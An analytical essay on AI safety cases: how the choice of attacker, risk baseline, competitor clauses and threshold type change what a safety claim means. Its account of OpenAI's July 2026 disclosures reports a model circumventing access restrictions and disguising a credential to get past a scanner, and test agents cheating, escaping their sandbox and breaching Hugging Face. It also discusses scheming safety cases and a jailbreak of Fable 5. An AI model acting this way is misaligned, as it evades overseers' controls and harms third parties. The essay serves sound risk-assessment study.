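Threat models for chatbots can also leave out some kinds of attacker. *How (not) to hack AI?* argues that research on jailbreaks, inputs that bypass a model's safeguards, concentrates on attackers with advanced optimisation methods and has mostly ignored people who keep pressing a model over a long conversation until it complies. Such people are very common, and a defence that withstands the optimised attacks may still fail against them.

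A company could claim that an attacker with an ordinary account, knowledge of its coding assistant's filters and up to 100 hours can't get working malware from the assistant. A tester who got working malware under these conditions in 40 hours would refute the claim. The claim doesn't cover attackers who steal the model's weights, though the company should probably consider that threat too.

### Safe against novices, unsafe against a group

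Whether a system is judged safe can depend entirely on which actor the threat model assumes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might argue that its safeguards keep the risk from an AI assistant low. The developer pays a red team to act as attackers and get harmful requests past the safeguards, and records how long it takes them. It then estimates how many real attackers would spend that long.

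The attackers in this safety case are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 each. One of its main premises is that the assistant can only create the relevant kind of risk by helping novices along one particular pathway.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker needs 600 hours of work to get everything required to shut down a hospital's computers. The developer will accept at most one successful attack per thousand years. The interested attackers are novices working alone in their spare time and a criminal group whose ten full-time staff can divide the work evenly.

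| | Novices | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 200 | 1 |
| Hours available per week | 20 each | 400 |
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | 30 weeks | 1.5 weeks |
| Chance of persisting that long | 1 in 1,000 | Certain |
| Chance of a successful attack after that | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Expected successful attacks per year | 0.0002 | 0.1 |

Against novices, the assistant is well within the limit. Against the group, the expected number of attacks is a hundred times the limit, even though the weights, safeguards and access rules are the same. The developer could truthfully claim that the assistant is safe against novices, but it would be wrong to drop the last two words. (The group might have managed some of these attacks without the assistant, which matters if the claim is comparative.)

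Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. It could still have been true that the same model gives an untrained individual too little help to develop them.

A developer that relies on safeguards should therefore test them against the strongest attacker they are meant to stop. Safeguards that hold up against the criminal group should also hold up against a novice, but the reverse doesn't follow.

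For a model that is supposed to lack a dangerous ability, Goemans and colleagues' template recommends starting with the "easiest" risk models, which require the least sophisticated abilities from the AI. They reason that a model that can't raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice is unlikely to cause serious concern elsewhere. This is plausible where harder attacks require all the abilities that easier ones do, plus others. It is less convincing where users need expertise to benefit from the model's help, because the model could then fail with beginners and still save an expert months of work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives some reason for caution, since AI didn't consistently give more help to either low-level or high-level attackers across its nine models of cyberattacks.

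### When the likely attacker is a state

The choice of actor in a threat model can also change which policy it supports. In Ngo's example, biological weapons, the usual worry is that terrorists will build a weapon using a model whose weights a developer has published, which is a reason against publishing. Ngo replies that militaries have probably been behind most of the worst biological weapons. A state that wants such a weapon will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes the weights, but published weights could help people who work on defences. If states are the main threat, the conclusion "might totally flip" and favour more open release.

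This depends on the state having good AI of its own. That seems likely for the richest states, but Anthropic's concern about moderately resourced programmes suggests that others might gain something from a published model. Terrorists also remain a threat when a developer starts to worry about states. On this argument, publishing makes sense only if it helps defenders more than it helps terrorists and weaker states combined. Zhang doubts that it helps defenders more in the case of cyberattacks, because they have to guard every route and an attacker needs only one to succeed.

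Ngo's example shows that the claim "publishing this model would increase the risk of biological weapons" is incomplete without a specified actor. Two people could agree about what the model can do and still disagree about publishing it because one is thinking of a terrorist cell and the other of a military laboratory.

### Whether the list of threats is complete

A developer that covers novices, criminal groups and states may still have missed something. If a safety case deals with threats 1 to *n*, the total risk is

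*R* = *R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ + *U*,

where *R*₁ is the expected harm from the first threat, and so on, and *U* is the expected harm from every threat that isn't on the list. (This assumes that the developer hasn't counted the same harm twice.) Evidence about the listed threats puts limits on *R*₁ to *R*ₙ and leaves *U* untouched. If *U* is large, every individual claim in the safety case can be true and the system can still be dangerous.

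Even if *U* were zero, the total could be too high, because ten threats, each with an expected harm just below the limit, would add up to nearly ten times the limit. Goemans and colleagues therefore want the developer to add an explicit side-claim that the breakdown covers all the major risks and that the acceptable risks don't add up to an unacceptable one.

A list of threats can easily be complete in a purely logical sense. Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, which covers every possible attack. Testers can work through the known kinds of conventional attack, but they can't test a model on attacks that nobody has thought of. For these, Goemans and colleagues rely on the developer to watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case and respond. The safety case then depends on the developer noticing in time what the list left out, rather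 than on the list being complete. This would not work for an attack that does all its damage on the first day. It also works badly for published weights, so Goemans and colleagues ask for more foresight when a developer releases a model openly.

Engineers can also try to lengthen the list of risks before release by working backwards from a harm to its possible causes, or by consulting published lists. The AI Risk Repository, maintained by MIT researchers, contains more than 1,700 risks. Ziosi and colleagues relay a warning that such lists can give a misleading sense of completeness. They add that databases of past incidents can't include what hasn't happened yet and, because they depend on voluntary reports, may over-represent incidents that attracted publicity.

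*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) would let a developer leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and would require the developer to write down why. For unknown risks, it recommends red teams that aren't restricted to a list of categories. Its example is a model that can read very long documents. A developer who assumes that a model can help with a biological weapon only by using knowledge from its training might overlook that this one could learn what it needs from papers the user gives it.

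Researchers can sometimes estimate how many threats a list leaves out. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the ones they catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team lists 40 threats, a second team independently lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60 per cent. If its 30 threats are also 60 per cent of all threats, there are about 50 in total. Together the teams have listed 46, which leaves about four that neither found. But teams that trained in the same places and read the same papers will tend to miss the same threats, so the true number will be higher than the estimate.

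One reason to involve outsiders is that they can notice what a safety case leaves out. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that an AI system couldn't scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals that its developers don't share. The reviewers could tell on their first reading that the safety case was incomplete. Among other things, they questioned its treatment of stealth, since a system doesn't need to be stealthy if nobody is monitoring it effectively.

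*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) criticizes an argument that a system can't do harm by scheming unless it has both stealth and awareness of its own situation, because the argument didn't first show that every route to harm requires both. Safety engineers ordinarily identify the routes to harm first, then address each in turn. The full safety case containing the argument makes up for this gap by going through the routes and adding further controls.

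None of these methods can prove that *U* is small. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) acknowledges that no agreed procedure ensures that threat modelling is complete. The checklist in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) asks only that a developer mark each step of its argument that assumes it has identified all the relevant cases, and look for risks beyond those that come to mind first. Readers can then see where the argument would fail if someone thought of another threat.

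### Two failures that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that one of its models had behaved in ways that its pre-deployment tests hadn't captured. The model could work on a problem by itself for very long periods, and only some OpenAI staff had access to it. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results to an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission. The model spent an hour getting round the restrictions on outside access and then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions.

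In threat-model terms, the new model had the same route available as earlier models but more time and persistence, and OpenAI had designed its tests for models that stop sooner. In another case, relevant to the argument about stealth, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential. The model disguised the credential to get it past the scanner and openly told the user it was doing so.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that looks at a whole sequence of actions rather than one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed tasks on which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, several weeks before it published the report. The replay is good evidence about the failures OpenAI already knew of but weaker evidence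 about others, and OpenAI itself concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

Also on 20 July, OpenAI's investigators linked its models to a more serious incident. Earlier that month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this largely to the agents trying to cheat on their tests, and calls it a "warning shot" about dangerous actions "that no human directed".

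OpenAI had some warning of this threat. One of its teams had seen agents get unauthorised internet access in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI asked the independent investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the public account of the earlier weeks comes largely from OpenAI.

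The tests also ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's released products have, because they were meant to find out what the models could do. Even a well-supported claim that a released product is safe for its customers would not have covered these tests. A threat model would have included Hugging Face only if someone had asked whom the tests themselves could harm.

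## Comparison classes and marginal risk

A criminal group that uses an AI assistant to shut down hospital computers might have carried out some of the attacks without it. Whether those attacks count toward the assistant's risk depends on the comparison class, or baseline, which is the situation against which someone measures that risk.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total amount of risk. Marginal risk is the risk with the system minus the risk in the baseline. If *R*(*W*) is the expected harm per year in situation *W*, the marginal risk of a system relative to baseline *B* is

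Δ*R* = *R*(situation with the system) − *R*(*B*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country would suffer 100 serious computer intrusions a year without AI. It suffers 120 with the AI models already available, and would suffer 126 if a company also released its new coding assistant. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a pre-AI baseline, which leaves out modern AI systems, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. The assistant's marginal risk is 26 intrusions on the pre-AI baseline and 6 on the post-AI baseline. If the limit is 10 extra intrusions a year, the same facts make the assistant fail on the pre-AI baseline and pass on the post-AI baseline.

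Both figures have a drawback. The post-AI figure leaves out the 20 intrusions that earlier models already cause. The pre-AI figure counts those 20 against the new assistant, which would therefore fail even if it added no intrusions, and blocking it would not bring the total back under the limit.

One way to avoid this problem is to imagine that the new assistant is the only AI system. If it would raise intrusions from 100 to 118 by itself, its marginal risk is 18. A harmless assistant would then pass. But the figures for different models can't be added to get the total risk, because an attack that two models would each help with would be counted twice.

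It also matters whose models are in the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a baseline that includes current AI systems could include the company's own models or only its competitors'. Suppose the company's earlier assistants account for 5 of the 120 intrusions.

| Comparison | Intrusions per year | Increase | Within the limit of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models and the new assistant, against no AI | 126 and 100 | 26 | No |
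| The new assistant alone, against no AI | 118 and 100 | 18 | No |
| All models and the new assistant, against competitors' models only | 126 and 115 | 11 | No |
| All models and the new assistant, against all existing models | 126 and 120 | 6 | Yes |

The company passes only if it treats its own past releases as part of the background.

The 6 extra intrusions are a 5 per cent increase on 120, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because 5 per cent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 per cent more deaths from shark attacks.

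### The baselines in use

Some researchers use a world without AI as the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates how likely each step of an attack would be without large language models, using historical frequencies, past cases and expert review, and then estimates how much the models add. This works less well for loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' wishes, because that risk is zero without AI and so the marginal risk equals the absolute risk.

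Internet search is a common baseline for assessing misuse risk. In an uplift study, researchers give one group of people an AI model and another group other tools, and compare how well the two groups do. A 2026 trial in biology, for example, gave its comparison group only the internet. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), tests of whether a model helps with weapons or hacking typically compare its answers with what a person could find online, whether or not the testers state this. This baseline is changing, because search engines now answer many queries with text from a language model.

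A third option is to compare against the technology of a fixed year. One threshold in Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is whether a well-resourced team developing new chemical or biological weapons could use the model to do what would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a few hundred or so world-leading specialists. Anthropic explains in a footnote that "otherwise" could mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the tools available in 2021. The two years are not equivalent, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in between.

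A developer can also compare a new model with its previous model, as Anthropic did when it claimed that Fable 5 gives hackers no uplift over Opus 4.8. This is convenient because the developer knows both models well and can run the same tests on them. But if the previous model was too dangerous, a new one that is no worse is also too dangerous.

Competitors' models are the most contentious baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least 6 of the 13 organisations with a safety framework referred to this baseline explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft, for instance, considers how much a model adds to "currently available tools and information", including open-weight models.

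Meta has perhaps the most demanding test for calling a model dangerous. A model reaches Meta's "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies each release a model that would let a terrorist carry out the same attack. On a literal reading of Meta's test, neither model would reach the threshold, because the terrorist could use the other one. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

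*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers were inconsistent in specifying which baseline they used. Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

### Human drivers as a baseline

When an AI system takes over a job from people, the natural comparison is with those people. The best-known example is the self-driving car, whose makers often claim that it is safer than a human driver. That claim is incomplete unless they specify the drivers, roads and injuries it covers.

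Suppose, again with invented numbers, that human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles on city streets and 1 on motorways, and drive half their miles on each. One company runs a self-driving fleet only in the city, and another runs one only on motorways.

| Injury crashes per million miles | City streets | Motorways | All miles driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| City fleet | 3 | None driven | 3 |
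| Motorway fleet | None driven | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The city fleet looks more dangerous than human drivers, and the motorway fleet looks safer, when each is compared with the average for all human miles. Both results reverse when each fleet is compared with humans driving on the same roads.

Human drivers also vary widely. Suppose drunk, exhausted and newly qualified drivers cover a tenth of the miles in the city and have 22 injury crashes per million miles, while everyone else has 2. The average is still 4. The city fleet, at 3, is safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a sober and experienced one. The right comparison depends on the decision. An experienced driver choosing between her own car and a self-driving taxi should compare 3 with 2. A city council should ask which journeys the taxis would replace. If they mostly take people home from bars, the relevant figure may be closer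 to 22.

The choice of which injuries to count can matter as much. A self-driving fleet could crash less often than human drivers but more severely, or injure fewer passengers but more cyclists. Recording practices can also distort the comparison. If a company logs every scraped bumper and human drivers report only serious crashes, the raw counts will make human drivers look safer than they are relative to the fleet. Deaths are less likely to go unreported, but they are so rare that a small fleet may have none.

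A lower rate also doesn't guarantee fewer injuries. The city fleet's rate is 25 per cent below the human average, but if cheap rides led people to travel 50 per cent further by car, injury crashes would rise from 4 to 4.5 for every million miles that people used to drive. Similarly, an AI assistant that makes half as many mistakes per task as a junior programmer will make more mistakes in total if it does ten times as much work.

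Transport regulators have long used a similar baseline. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation, known by its French initials GAMAB, that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Applying it requires knowing roughly how dangerous the existing system is. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) note in *MARIA* that organisations often don't know this, especially for old systems that people regard as safe by convention. For example, a bank whose staff have always reviewed loan applications may never have found out how many good applicants they turned away. Chen and colleagues therefore propose a way to compare an AI system with the process it would replace when nobody knows the correct answers. This comparison can at most show that the AI system is no worse than the existing process, which may itself perform poorly.

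### The case for marginal risk

Other industries used marginal risk long before AI developers did, but its use in debates about AI owes a lot to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Critics had said that open-weight models helped people to make weapons, commit fraud and spread disinformation, and the paper examined how much the models added to what people could already do.

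The basic argument is that a decision should depend on what it changes. If a library already has a manual on picking locks, a second copy will probably cause few burglaries, however dangerous the contents. Counting every burglary by a reader of the second copy would overestimate its effect, because most of those burglars could have borrowed the first.

Marginal risk also tends to be easier to measure. Williams and colleagues note that catastrophes are too rare and too dependent on circumstances to estimate their absolute probability with much confidence. Researchers can compare a group that has access to a model with one that doesn't, even if they don't know how many people want to build a biological weapon.

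The method does not always favour release. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues identify serious marginal risks from open models, such as people fine-tuning them to make sexual images of specific individuals without their consent. They also want analysts to consider defences. The existence of a defence doesn't show that the added risk is small. For example, police already deal with images of child sexual abuse, but AI-generated ones may overwhelm them. Defences can also improve in response to a new risk, sometimes with the help of the same models, and an estimate of the risk made on the day of release would then be too high.

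Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues allow comparisons with hypothetical situations as well as with the status quo, and the method does not require a post-AI baseline either. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights could compare that with offering the same model through its own servers. They recommend this partly because it forces people to examine how good the restricted version's defences are, instead of assuming that closed models are safe.

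### How a moving baseline drifts

If developers update the baseline after every release, each model can pass while the total keeps growing. Suppose a rule allows each new model to raise the risk by at most 10 per cent over the situation just before its release. After ten releases that each use the full allowance, the risk is

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

times the original. A country that began with 100 intrusions a year would have about 259. No single release broke the rule, and if every developer called its model "safe" on the strength of the rule, none of them misreported a measurement.

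A stricter limit on each release doesn't necessarily reduce the total risk. If the rule let each release raise the risk by only 5 per cent, and developers responded by releasing twice as often in smaller steps, twenty releases would still multiply the risk by about 2.7. The number of developers matters too. If ten companies each raised the risk by 1 per cent a month, the total risk would more than triple in a year.

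The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, calls this "risk creep". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns of exponential growth in risk, especially from open-weight models. Since a company can't withdraw published weights, each open release raises the baseline permanently, and comparing the next open release with the last one would be a "slippery slope".

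A fixed baseline prevents this kind of drift because the tenth model is compared with the same baseline as the first. But the Frontier Model Forum sees two problems with it. A developer that keeps to a fixed standard may fall behind others that don't, and the world changes for reasons unrelated to AI. The second problem depends partly on how the baseline is defined. Suppose that better conventional hacking tools would have raised intrusions from 100 to 110 over five years without any AI. Comparing today's count with the count five years ago would attribute those 10 extra intrusions to AI. Comparing it with what today's count would be without AI would not. This second baseline can rise or fall as the world changes, but it doesn't rise every time a company releases a model.

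A baseline without AI gets harder to estimate over time. Researchers can deny a comparison group access to an AI assistant, but its members may have learned to program with one, and the websites they consult may be full of AI output. By 2030, estimates of a world without AI could be largely guesswork.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. It doesn't ask them to abandon post-AI baselines. A developer could publish both figures, and a reader who saw "6 more than with existing models, 26 more than without AI" would know how much of the increase predates the new assistant.

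### Lowering safeguards because a competitor has

Some developers have gone further and reserved the right to weaken their own safeguards if a competitor's are weak. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and announce it publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

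According to Williams and colleagues, Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting the government. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened this exception. It might now lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous-capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

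The reasoning behind such clauses has roughly four premises:

1. A competitor offers a model with the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards.
2. People whom our safeguards stop will use the competitor's model instead.
3. Our safeguards therefore prevent very little harm.
4. A company need not pay for safeguards that prevent very little harm.

The first premise is hard to establish because developers struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. To assess a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete or flattering, and it may not know about the competitor's secret safeguards. Williams and colleagues add that competitive pressure gives companies a motive to overrate their own protections and underrate those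 of other companies.

The second premise applies mainly to misuse. Williams and colleagues argue that the risk stays the same only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 criminals try to misuse a company's AI assistant and its safeguards stop 90. If 70 per cent of those 90 know that a competitor's equally capable model would help them, and 80 per cent of those who know manage to switch, about 50 get help elsewhere and 40 give up. Removing the safeguards would then raise the number of criminals with AI help from about 60 to 100. If the company assumed that all 90 would switch, it would estimate the increase at zero.

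The calculation also leaves out criminals who use both models. One model might be good at finding weaknesses in an organization's network and the other at writing convincing emails to its staff, so an attack that would fail with either model alone could succeed with both.

The second premise doesn't really apply to accidents. A person who gets dangerous medical advice from a chatbot wasn't looking for it and wouldn't have gone to a competitor for it. If two chatbots give such advice, more people receive it than if only one does. The premise doesn't really apply to harmful actions by the system itself either. If one model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping its developer's control, a second with an independent 1 per cent chance raises the probability of at least one escape to 1.99 per cent. Williams and colleagues suggest the real figure could be higher, because escaped systems might exchange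 code and strategies.

The fourth premise is about ethics and law. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, where exposure in any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that he would have become ill without its dust, but some courts would hold all five liable. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. Biosecurity is a partial exception, since one more laboratory working on a virus that many others already handle may add little risk, but those laboratories work under strict regulation.

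The argument is strongest when the competitor's model is free to download, well known and easy to use, and the danger is misuse by people who would certainly find that model. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow a similar argument for security. According to Williams and colleagues, a company may take open models into account when deciding how well to protect its own weights, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if he can download a comparable one. The code is less clear about whether the same reasoning may justify weaker protection against harmful use.

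OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits the damage, though perhaps not by much. If a competitor's safeguards stop 10 per cent of attackers, a company that used to stop 90 per cent could reduce that to 11 per cent and still keep that part of its promise. The least careful developer would still determine how weak the others' safeguards may become.

Anthropic took a different approach in 2026. It now says that its earlier policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", and that what matters to society is the combined risk from all developers. This slightly overstates the contrast, because the earlier policy already contained the clause about competitors. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other developers from stricter recommendations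 for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone. It also makes some commitments that depend on competitors, but these work in the opposite direction from the old clause, since Anthropic aims to follow the stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers do too.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but raises the concern that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It helps that Anthropic's new risk reports are supposed to be candid about absolute risk even when a model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

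### Three reckless developers

Marginal risk is least informative when the total risk is very high. Suppose three developers are each building a system that has an 80 per cent chance of causing a global disaster, and that the chances are independent. The probability of disaster with *n* developers is 1 − 0.2ⁿ, which is 80 per cent with one developer, 96 per cent with two and 99.2 per cent with three. The third developer therefore adds only 3.2 percentage points to the total risk, even though its system is as dangerous as the first. If each system had a 1 per cent chance instead, the third developer would add about 0.98 percentage points, which is close to the risk its system poses alone.

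| Developers | Total risk at 80% each | Added by the last developer | Total risk at 1% each | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80 points | 1% | 1 point |
| 2 | 96% | 16 points | 1.99% | 0.99 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 3.2 points | 2.97% | 0.98 points |

When each developer's risk is small, the third developer adds almost as much risk as the first, so marginal risk is a fair measure of how dangerous its system is. The third adds only 3.2 percentage points when the risks are large, because the other two have probably caused a disaster already. It would add even less if the developers' systems shared flaws and tended to fail together.

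Under a limit of 5 points, the third developer would pass, and so would the other two if each took its competitors' plans as given. All three could go ahead, each truthfully saying it had added at most 3.2 points, and the world would face a 99.2 per cent chance of disaster. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* discusses whether a company should count the systems it expects competitors to build, and warns that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

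The third developer is right about the arithmetic. If it stopped and the others carried on, the risk would fall only from 99.2 to 96 per cent. It could also argue that by continuing it makes the others more careful, so that its marginal risk is negative. Anthropic argues similarly that if a careful developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument may be right, but it depends on a prediction about how competitors and governments would respond, which tests of the model can't confirm.

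The figure of 3.2 points measures what one company could achieve by stopping alone. If all three could agree to stop, the relevant comparison would be between 99.2 per cent and zero. So the right baseline depends partly on who is deciding. A single company has much more reason to treat the other companies' systems as fixed than a government that can regulate all three does.

### The dispute over Fable 5

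Anthropic and the US government disagreed publicly over a comparison of this kind in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking.

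Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) defended the model by comparing it with others. It said that the bypass had revealed only a few minor software flaws, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 had all found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also produced a demonstration of how to exploit one flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

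The marginal risk from what the bypass unlocked was close to zero on this post-AI baseline, because an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have obtained the same results from a model still on sale. Anthropic made the same type of claim about the whole product, saying that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry".

The government's baseline is harder to identify. According to Anthropic, the order gave no details of the security concern. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's response to concerns about the model, saying it had damaged the government's trust. That complaint is about the company's conduct and doesn't depend on what other models can do.

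Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* offers a better argument for the restriction. Anthropic had judged Mythos 5, which has the same weights and fewer safeguards, too dangerous to release publicly. If people could easily get past Fable 5's safeguards, the public would have something close to Mythos 5. The relevant comparison would then be between Mythos 5 and existing models, and Anthropic's tests found a large gap between them on hacking.

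Anthropic measured what this bypass had given its users, while the Center for AI Safety was concerned about what a better one might give them. Suppose that unrestricted public access to Mythos 5's abilities would cause 200 extra intrusions a year, and that the report raised an official's estimate of the chance of such access from 1 to 3 per cent. The expected number of extra intrusions would rise from 2 to 6, even if the reported bypass caused none. Anthropic would reply that the report should barely change the estimate. Testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, and Anthropic said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow ones. It added that a general standard of withdrawing models over a narrow bypass would halt essentially all releases by leading developers.

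The government lifted the order on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but refused more harmless requests. The company also said that government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. It is unclear from the settlement which comparison the government accepted, because the new classifier reduces the risk under any of them.

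Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have since begun work on a common scale for the severity of bypasses. Under Anthropic's proposal, the score would depend on how many kinds of attack a bypass helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it and how easily others could find it. It would also depend on "capability gain", meaning how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, and Anthropic counts other AI models among those tools. This is a post-AI baseline, so like others of its kind it will shift as new models are released. A bypass that scores high today could score low in a year, even if it still lets an attacker do the same things, because other companies have released models that allow those things without a bypass.

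## Kinds of threshold and what each one limits

The coding assistant that added 6 intrusions a year passed because the limit was 10. Few AI developers set limits on added harm like this. Most set limits on what a model can do, and some laws set thresholds for the computing power used to train it.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, compares three kinds of threshold. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers safeguards or a further decision when a model reaches it. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (single calculations on decimal numbers). The EU's AI Act, for instance, treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ of these operations as posing systemic risk, and puts stricter requirements on its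 provider.

| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Operations used in training | What the model can do | Probability and severity of harm |
| Example | More than 10²⁵ operations | Can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself | At most one attack a year that costs $10 million or more |
| How a developer checks it | By calculation, even before training | By testing the model | By estimating who will use the model, how, and with what results |
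| Connection with harm | Loose | Closer | Direct |

Thresholds can be set on compute, capability or risk, and the easier of these are to measure, the less closely they are related to harm. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will need, but a better training method can produce a more capable model with less compute. Koessler and colleagues therefore use compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Ideally they would base decisions on risk, but they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable. They recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set capability thresholds, and then base its decisions mainly on those thresholds.

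A company can skip the first step and still write down a capability threshold, but it then can't tell whether the threshold is in the right place. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define these by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. Koessler and colleagues found that companies were increasingly choosing capabilities, and that none appeared to have a clear limit on the probability and severity of harm.

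### Per conversation, per hour or per year

A risk threshold can take this form:

P(harm of at least severity *S* during one unit of exposure) ≤ *p*.

*p* means little without a unit of exposure, which might be a flight-hour, a year or a conversation. A chatbot that has 1.2 billion conversations a week could meet a limit of one serious harm per million conversations and still cause 1,200 serious harms every week. For someone who starts ten conversations a day, the same limit allows a chance of about 1 in 270 of serious harm in a year.

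A limit per conversation also allows more total harm as a product grows. If the company instead promised at most 12 serious harms a week, it would have to keep the rate to one per 100 million conversations, and to one per 200 million if use doubled. Conversations vary in length, too. An AI agent can work for three days on one request, so a limit reasonable for short answers about recipes may be far too loose for the agent.

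Safety-critical industries have chosen different units. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, American aviation guidance from 1988 holds that the probability of failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per flight-hour. A failure at that limit would happen about once every 20 years in a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year. The limit applies only to failures of the aircraft, so a crash caused by a pilot's mistake in a working aircraft doesn't count against it.

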